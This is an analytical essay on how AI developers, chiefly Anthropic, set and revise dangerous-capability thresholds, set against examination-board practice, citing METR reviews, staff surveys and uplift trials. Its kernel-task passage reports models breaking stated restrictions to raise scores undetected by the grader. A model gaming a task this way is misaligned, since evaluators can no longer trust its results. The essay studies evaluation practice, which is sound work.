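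Examiners can also score physical tasks by comparing people. *Readiness for Firefighting* describes a test for applicants in which tasks such as dragging a hose or a victim earn up to three points each, based on the mean and standard deviation of people's times. If examiners updated those figures as applicants got fitter, the same time would earn fewer points, even though the victim would reach safety just as quickly.

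Comparisons with people can still help examiners check a physical standard. *Evaluation of the relationship between occupational-specific task performance* reports that 18.7% of Cape Town's serving firefighters ran out of time or failed to complete all the tasks. They may not have been fit enough for the work, or the nine-minute limit may be stricter than the work requires. To find out, the service would need to know whether firefighters who take ten minutes do worse at real fires.

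## How have AI developers decided whether a model has crossed a threshold?

Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives the cut-offs the company chose for most of the dangerous capability evaluations it ran on that model. Most of these evaluations were rule-out tests, and Anthropic stresses that a high score only means the test can no longer rule the capability out. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, make the final decision on whether the model has crossed a threshold after seeing all the evidence.

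### Cut-offs for biological risk

Anthropic's policy at the time had two thresholds for weapons. The lower one was about helping people with basic technical training, and the higher one was about substantially helping a moderately resourced state weapons programme. The first four tests in the table were for the lower threshold and the rest were for the higher one. Anthropic has since replaced the higher threshold with its threshold for novel weapons.

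| Test | Cut-off | Basis of the cut-off | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology tasks | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | Fixed percentages | 84.5% and 91.2% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1% | Experts' average | 47.7% |
| Four sets of laboratory biology questions | Human level on all four | Human baselines | Reached on three |
| Getting past DNA-order screening | A working design for at least one of ten pathogens | Fixed outcome | Not reached |
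| Creative biology questions | None | Biology PhDs scored 14% on a subset | 52.4% |
| Six computational biology tasks | A lower and an upper bound for each | Chosen with outside partners | Passed three lower bounds |
| Bioinformatics | 62.3% | Experts with relevant PhDs | 73.2% |
| Protocol-writing trial | Uplift above 2×, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18 | Control group, or a fixed count | 1.97× and 5.8 failures |

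Anthropic used both human baselines and fixed criteria, sometimes within a single test. It gives reasons for some of its choices. For bioinformatics, it argues that a model that can't speed up experts at basic tasks is unlikely to reach the higher threshold, which is a good reason to treat a low score as reassuring. But it doesn't explain why it set the virology cut-offs at 50% and 80%.

Those percentages also depend on how many tries the model gets. On one of the two virology tasks, the model gets credit if any of five attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and every part of the task is equally hard, a model that succeeds on 27.5% of attempts will score 80% (1 − 0.725⁵). Opus 4.5's 91.2% would correspond to a success rate of about 38.5% per attempt. Counting the best of five makes sense only if a user could tell which attempt had worked.

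Anthropic also tested several versions of the model from different stages of training, including some without safeguards, and reported the highest score on each automated biology test. This is a sensible way to avoid false negatives, but it favors the model in comparisons with people. Suppose five versions are equally capable and each score has a random error of about 2 points. The highest score will be about 2.3 points too high on average, while the expert baseline, an ordinary mean, has no such bias.

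Anthropic declined to set a pass mark for creative biology. It expected that a model with a low score would be no use for inventing weapons, but it couldn't say what score would be worrying. Comparing each model with its predecessor didn't solve the problem, because of what Anthropic called a "frog-boiling effect", the same ratcheting that McCaslin and colleagues warn about. Opus 4.5 scored less than 4 points higher than its predecessor.

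### An uplift of 1.97

The protocol-writing trial came closest to its cut-off. Anthropic had announced both figures in advance and called them highly conservative, because a single critical failure would probably ruin a protocol. Biologists using Opus 4.5 scored 0.668 on average, 1.97 times the control group's average, and made an average of 5.8 critical failures (Anthropic later reported 5.6). Anthropic classed the result as below the rule-out threshold.

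The uplift was just below the threshold of 2. The control group had 11 members and must have averaged about 0.339. If one of them had scored about 6 points lower out of 100, the uplift would have been above 2. An examination board in this position would want to know how often a repeat of the trial would put the uplift above 2. With groups this small, that would probably happen quite often.

The later trial of Mythos Preview also counted failures out of a possible 18, and participants averaged 4.3. Mythos Preview would therefore have met the cut-off Anthropic had set for Opus 4.5, which was fewer than 4.5 failures. This doesn't mean it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic had described the cut-off as an important signal of increasing capability, had reserved the right to revise it, and had warned that the ability to write a protocol may be a poor predictor of the ability to carry one out.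 But meeting the cut-off had no definite consequence, which makes it weaker than a pass mark.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic decided that Opus 4.5 didn't cross the higher biology threshold, but admitted that the case was "less clear" than it would have liked, partly because it knew too little about state weapons programmes. The information it needed was restricted, so it couldn't work out how a score on its tests would translate into help for such a programme, and better tests wouldn't have solved this problem.

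When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, it used the phrase "zone of ambiguity" for cases where a model does too well on quick tests for developers to rule out a dangerous capability, but there is no good evidence that the model has it. These cases arise because the tests are useful mainly for showing that a model lacks a capability, not that it has one.

A made-up example shows how lopsided they can be. Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model is over the threshold. Their test is so easy that 95% of models over the threshold would exceed the cut-off, as would 60% of models under the threshold.

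- If the model scores below the cut-off, the chance that it is over the threshold falls from 30% to about 5%.
- If it scores above the cut-off, the chance rises only to about 40%.

A developer with the second result has learned little and has to decide what to do at 40%. It could commission a *rule-in test*, a harder test where success is evidence that the model has the capability. These tests take longer to build and run, and Anthropic says that even passing one doesn't automatically settle the matter. The developer could also act as if the model had crossed the threshold.

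OpenAI did something close to this when it tightened security around Astra a month before classing it as Critical for hacking. Anthropic took a similar approach to autonomy. In the Opus 4.5 card, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable, although its policy required one only for models above the threshold. This let it comply with the policy without having to judge borderline cases correctly. It has continued to judge whether models cross the threshold for novel weapons.

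A developer needs a reference point outside its own models to tell whether a new model is near a threshold. Google DeepMind's comparison of Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models didn't provide one.

### The verdicts on novel weapons

As the automated tests lost their value, Anthropic came to base its verdicts on the opinions of experts who worked with the models. For Opus 4.5, a biosecurity specialist spent two days discussing weapon ideas with the model and then wrote a report, which was not scored against a numerical cut-off. The specialist found some of the model's ideas credible, unlike those of earlier models, and Anthropic treated this as a preliminary warning sign. For Mythos Preview, the reassuring opinions came from the outside experts who had graded biologists' plans.

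Anthropic again reached a reassuring verdict on Mythos 5.1, a later model, concluding that it could not replace the rare specialists a well-resourced team would need. Anthropic's main evidence was that testers found the model's strategic judgment poor, its ideas below expert level, and its technical advice badly calibrated.

Outside reviewers of the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably stays below the threshold, but they thought the evidence was thin. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Three is too few because, if a quarter of all suitable experts would have been alarmed by the model, a random group of three would include none of them 42% of the time (0.75³), compared with about 6% for a group of ten.

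The reviewers also suspected that one of the automated tests, on modelling and designing RNA sequences, understated what the model could do. Human participants had two to three hours, which is worth $300 to $750 at the $150 to $250 an hour that such specialists earn. The model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens of text, which cost about $50 at the price of Fable 5.1, a related model. Models often do better on hard problems with more computing power, so a fairer comparison might have given the model a bigger budget.

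Their strongest complaint was that Anthropic gave outsiders a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to examine for other risks, such as autonomy, but apparently not for chemical and biological ones. Anthropic could have let outsiders test for those too, or at least let someone check the private evidence, as SecureBio had done for one of its risk reports. An independent second opinion matters more when a verdict depends on a few people's opinions, because readers have no score to check.

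### Cut-offs in expert hours

The same shift from scores to opinions happened faster in autonomy evaluations. In November 2025, Anthropic's threshold for AI research was the ability to "fully automate" the job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. To rule this out, Anthropic used sets of research tasks, some with cut-offs based on experts' work.

One task is to speed up a *kernel*, a small program that does the heavy calculation inside an AI model. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about one hour to make it 4 times as fast and about eight hours to make it 200 times as fast. It set the cut-off at 100 times, which corresponds to between four and a half and five and a half hours of expert work, depending on how one interpolates between the two estimates. Opus 4.5's best attempt made the kernel 252 times as fast, exceeding the eight-hour estimate, and its average was also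 above the cut-off.

A cut-off in hours is easier to interpret than a bare "100 times", but it still isn't connected to the threshold. An entry-level researcher who could do only five-hour tasks specified by somebody else could not do the job adequately. Anthropic acknowledged this and described the tasks as the sort a junior researcher might meet in a day. While models failed the tasks, it made sense to use them to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold.

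Two other results were close to the line:

- On a second set of research tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 against a cut-off of 0.6. If these were simple pass-or-fail tasks, Anthropic would have needed about 60,000 of them for a gap of 0.004 to exceed two standard errors.
- On a set of 45 hard programming problems, it solved 21, and the cut-off was more than half. This test was for a lower checkpoint, covering work that takes an engineer two to eight hours, yet Anthropic had picked problems estimated to take more than *one* hour. Some may have been too easy for the purpose.

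High scores can also be misleading. Anthropic dropped two versions of the kernel task that restricted which speed-ups were allowed. Its software kept prompting models for further improvements, which often led them to break the restrictions, and the automatic grader did not detect this. The scores therefore reflected both skill and a tendency to ignore instructions.

By the time of Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, the benchmarks were no longer much use. Anthropic reported that this model too had roughly reached the cut-offs. It based its decision mainly on a survey and on staff members' impressions of how the model handled long, complex work.

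### The survey of 16 staff

Sixteen Anthropic employees answered the survey. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could be a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold.

Five of the 16 had initially chosen an answer other than the lowest one. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Staff also estimated how much the model had raised their productivity, with answers ranging from 30% to 700%.

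METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the reasoning in the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). It raises several objections, and the one about the answer options seems to me the most damaging.

The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could do the job, they would all have ticked that box, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. No developer would normally treat a 40% chance as ruling something out. METR suggests adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write any percentage they like.

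The follow-up is also a problem, because Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk. An Angoff panel hears from the judges with the highest and lowest ratings. Questioning only one side means that second thoughts can move the result in only one direction. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no sign of strong pressure, but it did find that one of the five had never directly answered the question, though Anthropic had counted that person as a no. METR (2026) published its original review alongside an updated one, which assumes that Anthropic will correct this.

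The survey's wording may also have influenced staff's answers. Its introduction described the survey as one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and the key table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Even with neutral wording, 16 people would be a small sample. If they had been chosen at random from staff and all had sincerely answered no, up to 17% of their colleagues could still have answered yes (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

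METR doubts that people are good at judging how much AI helps their work. In its 2025 trial, developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Participants in a later METR survey (2026) reported a median threefold increase in speed from AI tools, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. METR saw tentative reasons to think even these answers were too high.

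Progress could speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, even if people still chose the direction. Anthropic did not account for this when it reasoned that the risk from automated research is low if a model can't fully automate research.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mostly for different reasons. It relied mainly on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a whole field of research. Much of that evidence didn't exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the evidence in the original report alone.

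### From productivity to progress

A doubling in the rate of progress can cross Anthropic's current threshold for AI research, so staff members' estimates of their own productivity matter only if someone can convert them into a rate of progress. Anthropic published a survey-based estimate that Mythos Preview had made staff about 4 times as productive, but it wasn't obvious what this meant. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a demanding interpretation, in which Anthropic would be just as happy if every technical employee lost all AI help but could do four hours' work in each hour. The post calls it very unlikely that the models were that useful.

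Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a rough way to do the conversion. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then:

speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays the same, making researchers 4 times as productive only doubles the pace of algorithmic progress. In Anthropic's example, algorithms and computing power each contribute half of ordinary progress, so overall progress would be 1.5 times as fast. To double the pace of overall progress, algorithms would have to improve 3 times as fast, which requires researchers to be 9 times as productive.

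| Researchers' productivity | Speed of algorithmic progress | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 2× | 1.5× |
| 9× | 3× | 2× |
| 12× | 3.5× | 2.2× |

On these assumptions, even a true fourfold gain would have left Anthropic well under the threshold. Cotra estimates that a doubling now requires about a tenfold gain, because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The square root is a convenient simplification, though, and weighting labour and computing power differently would change every number in the table.

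### Has progress at Anthropic doubled?

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report concluded that its model had not crossed the threshold, though SiliconANGLE noted that the company was less confident than before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below the threshold of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private report implied 1.97, which is coincidentally the same as the uplift in the Opus 4.5 trial. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

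METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning.

METR published that review on November 5 together with a larger investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried out the investigation. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

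Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear specifications, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the interval is read as a rough probability distribution, there is about a two-in-five chance that the true figure is above 2.

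The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other choices matter at least as much:

| What the estimate includes | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, with recent unreleased ones | 1.9× |
| The same, under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Anthropic's models, before adding the newest unreleased ones | About 1.7× |
| Models from all developers | 1.4× |

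Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the 1.7 comes from an earlier Anthropic system card. The unreleased models make it harder to believe that Mythos was a single jump with no lasting change in the trend, though that would be a reasonable conclusion from the released models alone. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

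### Which baseline?

METR measured "twice as fast" against the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but people who repeated the finding often changed this baseline without saying so. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, and Cotra's summary compares the past year with the twelve months before it. The choice of baseline matters because Anthropic made relatively slow progress for a while before late 2025, and a slow baseline makes any later improvement look larger.

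Anthropic's threshold uses a stricter baseline than METR's: the *fastest* rate Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much. METR's baseline is closer to an average. If the fastest sustained rate was 20% above that average, an acceleration of 1.9 times METR's baseline would be about 1.6 times Anthropic's.

Applying the threshold also requires estimating how fast progress would be without much help from AI. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but stressed how uncertain this was. If its central estimates are right, progress is now 2 times as fast as it was before the acceleration, and would have been 1.2 times as fast without AI. Progress is therefore about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI (2 ÷ 1.2). For AI to have doubled the rate of progress, with the same 80% share, the overall rate would have to be about 2.7 times the old one. That is higher than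 METR's best guess but within the range that wouldn't surprise it.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, reads the evidence differently and concludes that Anthropic seems to have crossed the threshold already. As she summarizes the policy, progress must be twice as fast as the best earlier rate, and automation must be a plausible cause. METR's judgment rests partly on evidence that outsiders can't see, so it's hard to say that she is wrong. Anthropic had just written in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and its determination that it had met the threshold also dates from November.

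The disagreement is partly about facts, which more data would help resolve, and partly about what the threshold's wording requires. A panel that had settled the wording in advance, with worked examples like these, would have helped with the disagreement over wording.

### What an examination board would have to record

Anthropic's practice meets some of the requirements that the 2014 testing Standards set for a licensing board. It announced the cut-offs for its protocol trial beforehand, it has different people test a model and make the decision, and an internal team criticises the testers' report before it reaches the CEO. A licensing board similarly divides the work between its panel and its policymakers, but Anthropic sells the models it judges, which a licensing board doesn't usually do.

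The survey of 16 staff would have more trouble meeting a board's standards. METR asked Anthropic to describe better what access participants had to the model and for how long, which a board would routinely record. A board would also keep both rounds of answers, because "Eleven of 16 chose the lowest option at first, and 15 did after follow-up" describes the evidence much better than "none of the participants" does. And it would train the judges first. If several people were forecasting a different threshold, as Anthropic concluded, Anthropic had skipped the step in which panellists agree on what they are judging.

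Confidentiality explains some of what is missing from the public record. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about acceleration, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Examination boards also keep questions secret so they can reuse them, but they can still publish how many judges they had and how far apart the ratings were. METR's team members did not all agree that progress had doubled, and METR could similarly list each person's estimate without revealing the evidence behind it.

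## What happens to each kind of standard as models and people change?

A licensing board can keep the same pass mark for nurses for a long time because new nurses change little from year to year. AI developers work under less stable conditions, since new models arrive every few months and the people evaluators compare them with start using AI themselves.

### When the control group gets better tools

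Suppose a developer runs an uplift trial for every new model, and novices attempt the same laboratory task in each trial. The control group can use whatever tools are common at the time, including the previous model.

| Tools | Novices who finish | Uplift over the previous tools | Uplift over the tools of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2023 | 5% | | |
| Model A | 7% | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Model B | 10% | 1.4× | 2.0× |
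| Model C | 14% | 1.4× | 2.8× |
| Model D | 20% | 1.4× | 4.0× |
| Model E | 28% | 1.4× | 5.6× |

Each model looks like a modest improvement over the last. If the developer has promised to act on a twofold uplift, it will never have to, even though novices have become more than five times as likely to succeed. If the control group were limited to 2023 tools, the developer would have to act at Model B.

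Experts' scores can also change over time. OpenAI's o3 scored 44% on the Virology Capabilities Test, twice the virologists' average. If the virologists had used o3 during the test and scored 50%, o3 would have been below expert level even though its own score was still 44%.

People may also get worse at working without AI. If only 3% of today's novices could finish the task with 2023 tools, rather than 5%, Model E's uplift would be 9.3-fold instead of 5.6-fold, even though the model had not changed.

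### Freezing the comparison at a date

Anthropic and OpenAI tie some of their comparisons to the tools of a past year. This keeps the written standard fixed, but evaluators then have to reproduce the conditions of that year. A control group with no AI would be too weak for Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold, which allows the best models of 2023. Evaluators could give the control group one of those models, if its developer still runs it. But today's internet contains answers written by newer models, and participants may remember things they learned from newer models.

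Evaluators could also keep the results of an old control group and compare every new model with them. Any change in the recruits or the time allowed would then look like an effect of the model. In Anthropic's protocol trials, people using Opus 4.5 had fewer critical failures than people using its successor, possibly because the Opus 4.5 group had an extra day.

Evaluators could also compare each new model with the previous one, so nobody would have to work without AI, and multiply the results. The product of the five uplifts in the table would give the total since 2023, but the errors would multiply too. Suppose each trial measures a 1.4-fold uplift with a 95% interval from 0.95 to 2.1. If the errors are independent, the interval for the 5.6-fold total runs from about 2.3 to 13.5. Evaluators could conclude that uplift has more than doubled, which none of the five trials could show alone,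 but they would have little basis for judging whether novices are three times or twelve times as likely to succeed.

When evaluators need people to work without AI, the volunteers become less typical each year. METR found that more developers were refusing to take part in its productivity experiment. Suppose 40% of researchers work four times as fast with AI, the rest work 1.5 times as fast, and everyone in the first group refuses to join a trial. The average speed-up is 2.5-fold, but the trial measures 1.5-fold. If 70% of researchers are in the first group a year later, the average rises to 3.25-fold, but the trial still measures 1.5-fold and shows no increase in how much AI helps.

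### Comparing a model with its competitors

Developers sometimes choose a moving baseline on purpose. *Marginal risk analysis* estimates how much a model adds to the danger that other developers' models already pose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes it as arguing that the company's systems add relatively little risk, given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

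Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy was to reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. It can now go ahead partly on the grounds that its models add little to the risk other developers already create, even if it thinks the industry's overall risk is high. It must then explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how that comparison affected its assessment, what the benefits of going ahead are, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must both approve the decision.

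A narrower clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI may do this only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Anthropic argues for allowing marginal analysis because a careful developer can make things worse by stopping alone. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. GovAI thinks that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave commitments in place that it won't follow. But GovAI leaves open whether the new policy will do more good than harm. It thinks that depends on how Anthropic applies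 the policy and how other companies react, and it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Marginal analysis can also miss a large risk that several developers create together. Suppose five developers offer equally capable models, and there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe if attackers can use at least one of them. Removing one model would leave attackers with four others, so each developer can correctly calculate that its own model adds no risk. The five marginal risks add up to zero, although the total risk is 10%. The word "unavoidably" in Anthropic's definition therefore matters, because one developer acting alone can't avoid the risk from the other four models, but all five acting together could, and so could a government.

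Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. In the example, it would have to report the 10%. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August 2026 edition, Mowshowitz welcomes Anthropic's coverage of both absolute and marginal risk. Reporting a high absolute risk doesn't oblige Anthropic to reduce it, but it gives regulators a figure that no developer's marginal analysis would contain.

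Some of Anthropic's promises about safeguards are also norm-referenced. If all its close competitors can make a strong case that their most capable models are safe, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay its own models until it has done so. If it is clearly ahead of everyone, it will delay its models as needed to make a strong case that they are safe, but only while it has a significant lead. Both promises apply only to models past its threshold for automated research, so neither would cover a model that was dangerous only because it could help people make biological weapons.

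### How Anthropic's thresholds have moved

A fixed criterion doesn't change when people get better tools, but its authors can rewrite it. The changelog of Anthropic's policy is an unusually full record of such changes, because the company gives reasons for most of them.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication, meaning roughly that a model could copy itself and keep itself running without human help. A model that crossed it would have needed stronger safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic turned the threshold into a "checkpoint", and reaching it leads only to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and had since concluded that this level of ability didn't require the stronger safeguards.

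In the same revision, Anthropic stopped committing to particular tests in advance. Its staff would instead make an overall case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic argued that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also dropped a required sixfold safety buffer, because the science wasn't mature enough to determine how large it should be. These are good reasons, given how quickly rule-out tests have saturated. But outsiders lost a way to check Anthropic's verdicts, because a developer that names its test and cut score in advance can't easily explain away a high result.

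After completely rewriting its policy in February 2026, Anthropic revised the thresholds three more times that year. In April, it reworded the threshold for automated research, describing the changes as mostly clarifications. In May, it changed the threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". In July, it reworded the research threshold again so that steady progress would not meet it, even if progress would have slowed without AI. It admitted that the idea behind this threshold, the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI, had "proven difficult to operationalize".

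Anthropic lists both new thresholds near the start of its August risk report, among the changes since the previous edition. The change to the novel-weapons threshold is more troubling. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The August report concludes that Anthropic's models may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold, though they might well have met the old one.

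### Learning from experience or moving the line?

The new wording for novel weapons is clearer, since evaluators can picture replacing a specialist more easily than "significant" help. But it demands much more of a model. If a team already has a world-leading specialist, a model that cuts its work from five years to one gives significant help without replacing anyone. Mowshowitz thinks replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. Anthropic could have made the old threshold clearer without raising it so much, for example by specifying how far a model must increase such a team's chance of success.

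The July change to the research threshold also came at an awkward time. It took effect on July 8, and the August report covers models as of July 15, only a week later. METR thinks those models had plausibly crossed the threshold. But the new exemption probably didn't decide the verdict, because it applies when progress is no faster than it used to be, and METR later concluded that Anthropic's progress had probably about doubled.

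In November, Anthropic determined that it had met the research threshold, without rewording it first. This also counts against the suspicion that it moves a threshold when a model gets close. But it disclosed the determination in a stock-market filing, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications".

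Even if the threshold stays the same, a developer can weaken a standard by changing what it must do when a model crosses that threshold. Anthropic originally promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. Its own plans for the research threshold now include ambitious security projects, logging of all critical AI development, and risk reports with outside review. It recommends that the whole industry be able to show strong protection even against the most capable states, but says it can't commit to meeting that standard alone.

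Mowshowitz expects developers to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed even if it is technically below the threshold. He accepts that developers must sometimes relax their rules, because they would never write strict ones if they couldn't. But he thinks they should need much stronger reasons than they do now, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold, and should be willing to accept real disadvantages to keep a rule they have come to think is mistaken.

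Last-minute revisions are also suspect because people have more reason to re-examine a threshold that is too strict, which gets in the way of a release, than one that is too lenient. Suppose a developer reviews each threshold only when a model is about to cross it, and wrongly relaxes it 30% of the time. After three such reviews, there is a 66% chance that it has mistakenly weakened its standards at least once. Scheduled reviews of all the thresholds would catch those that are too lenient as well as those that are too strict. Anthropic took a step towards this in March 2025, when it promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds every time it upgraded its safeguards.

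Readers could judge a revision more easily if the developer assessed the same models under both the old and new wording. If the verdicts are the same, the timing of the revision hardly matters, but if they differ, the developer has to explain why the old verdict was wrong. Anthropic's board currently has to approve changes to the company's policy, in consultation with the Trust. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, but it did not request one for the August edition.

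### How examination boards keep a standard constant

Examination boards have to change their questions every year, because candidates share them. If the average mark rises, the new paper may be easier or the new candidates may be better. To find out which, boards include some of the same questions, called *anchor items*, in both papers. They then adjust the pass mark for any difference in difficulty, a process called *equating*.

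Suppose last year's candidates averaged 62 out of 100 on an exam with a pass mark of 60. This year's paper repeats twenty of the questions as anchors. Candidates averaged 12 marks on those questions last year and 14 this year, so this year's candidates are better. If each extra anchor mark usually goes with five extra marks on the whole paper, this year's candidates would have averaged 72 on last year's paper. They averaged only 66 on the new one, so it must be six marks harder, and the exam board lowers the pass mark to 54. Without the anchors, the board might have taken the higher average to mean the paper was four marks easier, and raised the pass mark to 64.

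Developers could use the same method when they replace a saturated benchmark, but they would have to choose the anchors carefully. Questions that every model gets right can't show which models are better. The anchors also have to stay secret for longer than the other questions, which is harder, because they are used for longer. If this year's two extra anchor marks had come only from leaked answers, the correct pass mark would be 64, and equating would have set it ten marks too low. For a dangerous capability, that would mean more false positives. If a model refused the anchors more often than the other questions, it would seem less able than it was, so the new test would look too easy and the cut score would end up too high.

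AI evaluators have a big advantage over examination boards because they can give an unchanged model both the old and new tests from a fresh start, whereas a person who takes two tests may learn from the first or get tired. If an old model that scored exactly 60, the cut score on the old test, gets 52 on the new one, then 52 is a natural place for the new cut. This requires developers to keep old models available and test them with the same tools and computing budget each time.

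However, one model isn't enough to link two tests reliably. On the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 and o1 both scored 59% in the easier format, but in the recommended format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Converting the experts' 22.1% average to the easier format would add 15 points using o3, for a baseline of about 37%, but 24 points using o1, for a baseline of about 46%. The results may differ because the two formats don't measure quite the same skill.

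### Can evaluators measure how much better a model is?

The Epoch Capabilities Index extends this kind of linking to many benchmarks. Anthropic's internal version of it is the main public evidence that the company's progress has sped up. Different models take overlapping sets of tests, and a statistical model estimates how capable each AI model is and how difficult each benchmark is:

expected score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

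Here σ is the same S-shaped logistic curve that METR uses for time horizons, and α measures how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model that scores 50% has a capability equal to the benchmark's difficulty. If α is 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above that difficulty and one that scores 27% is one unit below it, so the stronger model is three units ahead.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that those units don't measure equal amounts of capability. On an *interval scale*, such as degrees Celsius, one more unit always means the same increase. Lewis thinks AI capability has no such scale. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but not 50% better.

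The index doesn't solve this problem, because the size of its units comes from the assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve. Lewis points out that other curves can fit the scores about as well. If each benchmark may have its own curve, the scores still rank the models by capability, but they no longer measure the gaps between them. Benchmark designers also choose questions that separate current models, so a trend in the index may partly reflect how the benchmarks have changed.

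The same progress looks very different when measured by METR's time horizon. Lewis observes that if equal increases in hours meant equal increases in capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be bigger than all the progress before it.

Lewis's argument matters little for a cut score on a single test, because evaluators only need to know whether a model is above or below the line. It matters more for thresholds about the rate of progress. Suppose an index normally rises by 10 points a year and then rises from 110 to 130 in one year. If every point represents the same real improvement, progress was twice as fast that year. But if each point above 120 represents only half as much, the rise is worth 15 ordinary points, and progress was only 1.5 times as fast. Evaluators can't tell from benchmark scores which interpretation is right. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic was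 1.9 times as fast depends on a choice of this kind.

Anthropic partly avoids the problem by defining its doubling in terms of effective computing power. Researchers could in principle measure how much more computing power last year's methods would need to match a new model. This wouldn't require an interval scale, because they would only have to recognise when two models were equally good. But few developers would use that much computing power on obsolete methods just to check, so they have to extrapolate from smaller experiments.

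### When models are better than everyone tested

Comparisons with people lose information once models are far enough ahead. Lewis gives the example of chess, where the best programs would never lose to a human, so two programs of different strength could have the same record against people. Top programs mostly draw when they play each other from the normal starting position, so tournaments use unbalanced positions to separate them. Lewis asks whether this still measures how good they are at chess. AI evaluators could have the same problem if they write ever stranger questions to separate superhuman models and the questions become less relevant to the danger.

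Beating everyone in a baseline is also weaker evidence if the baseline is small. If a model outscores all of 30 randomly chosen experts, up to about 10% of experts could still be better than it (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). A threshold such as replacing a world-leading specialist depends on how the model compares with those top experts.

Uplift trials remain informative for longer because they measure what a model lets people do, not how it ranks against them. They stop being informative when almost everyone succeeds with the previous model, and evaluators then need a harder task.

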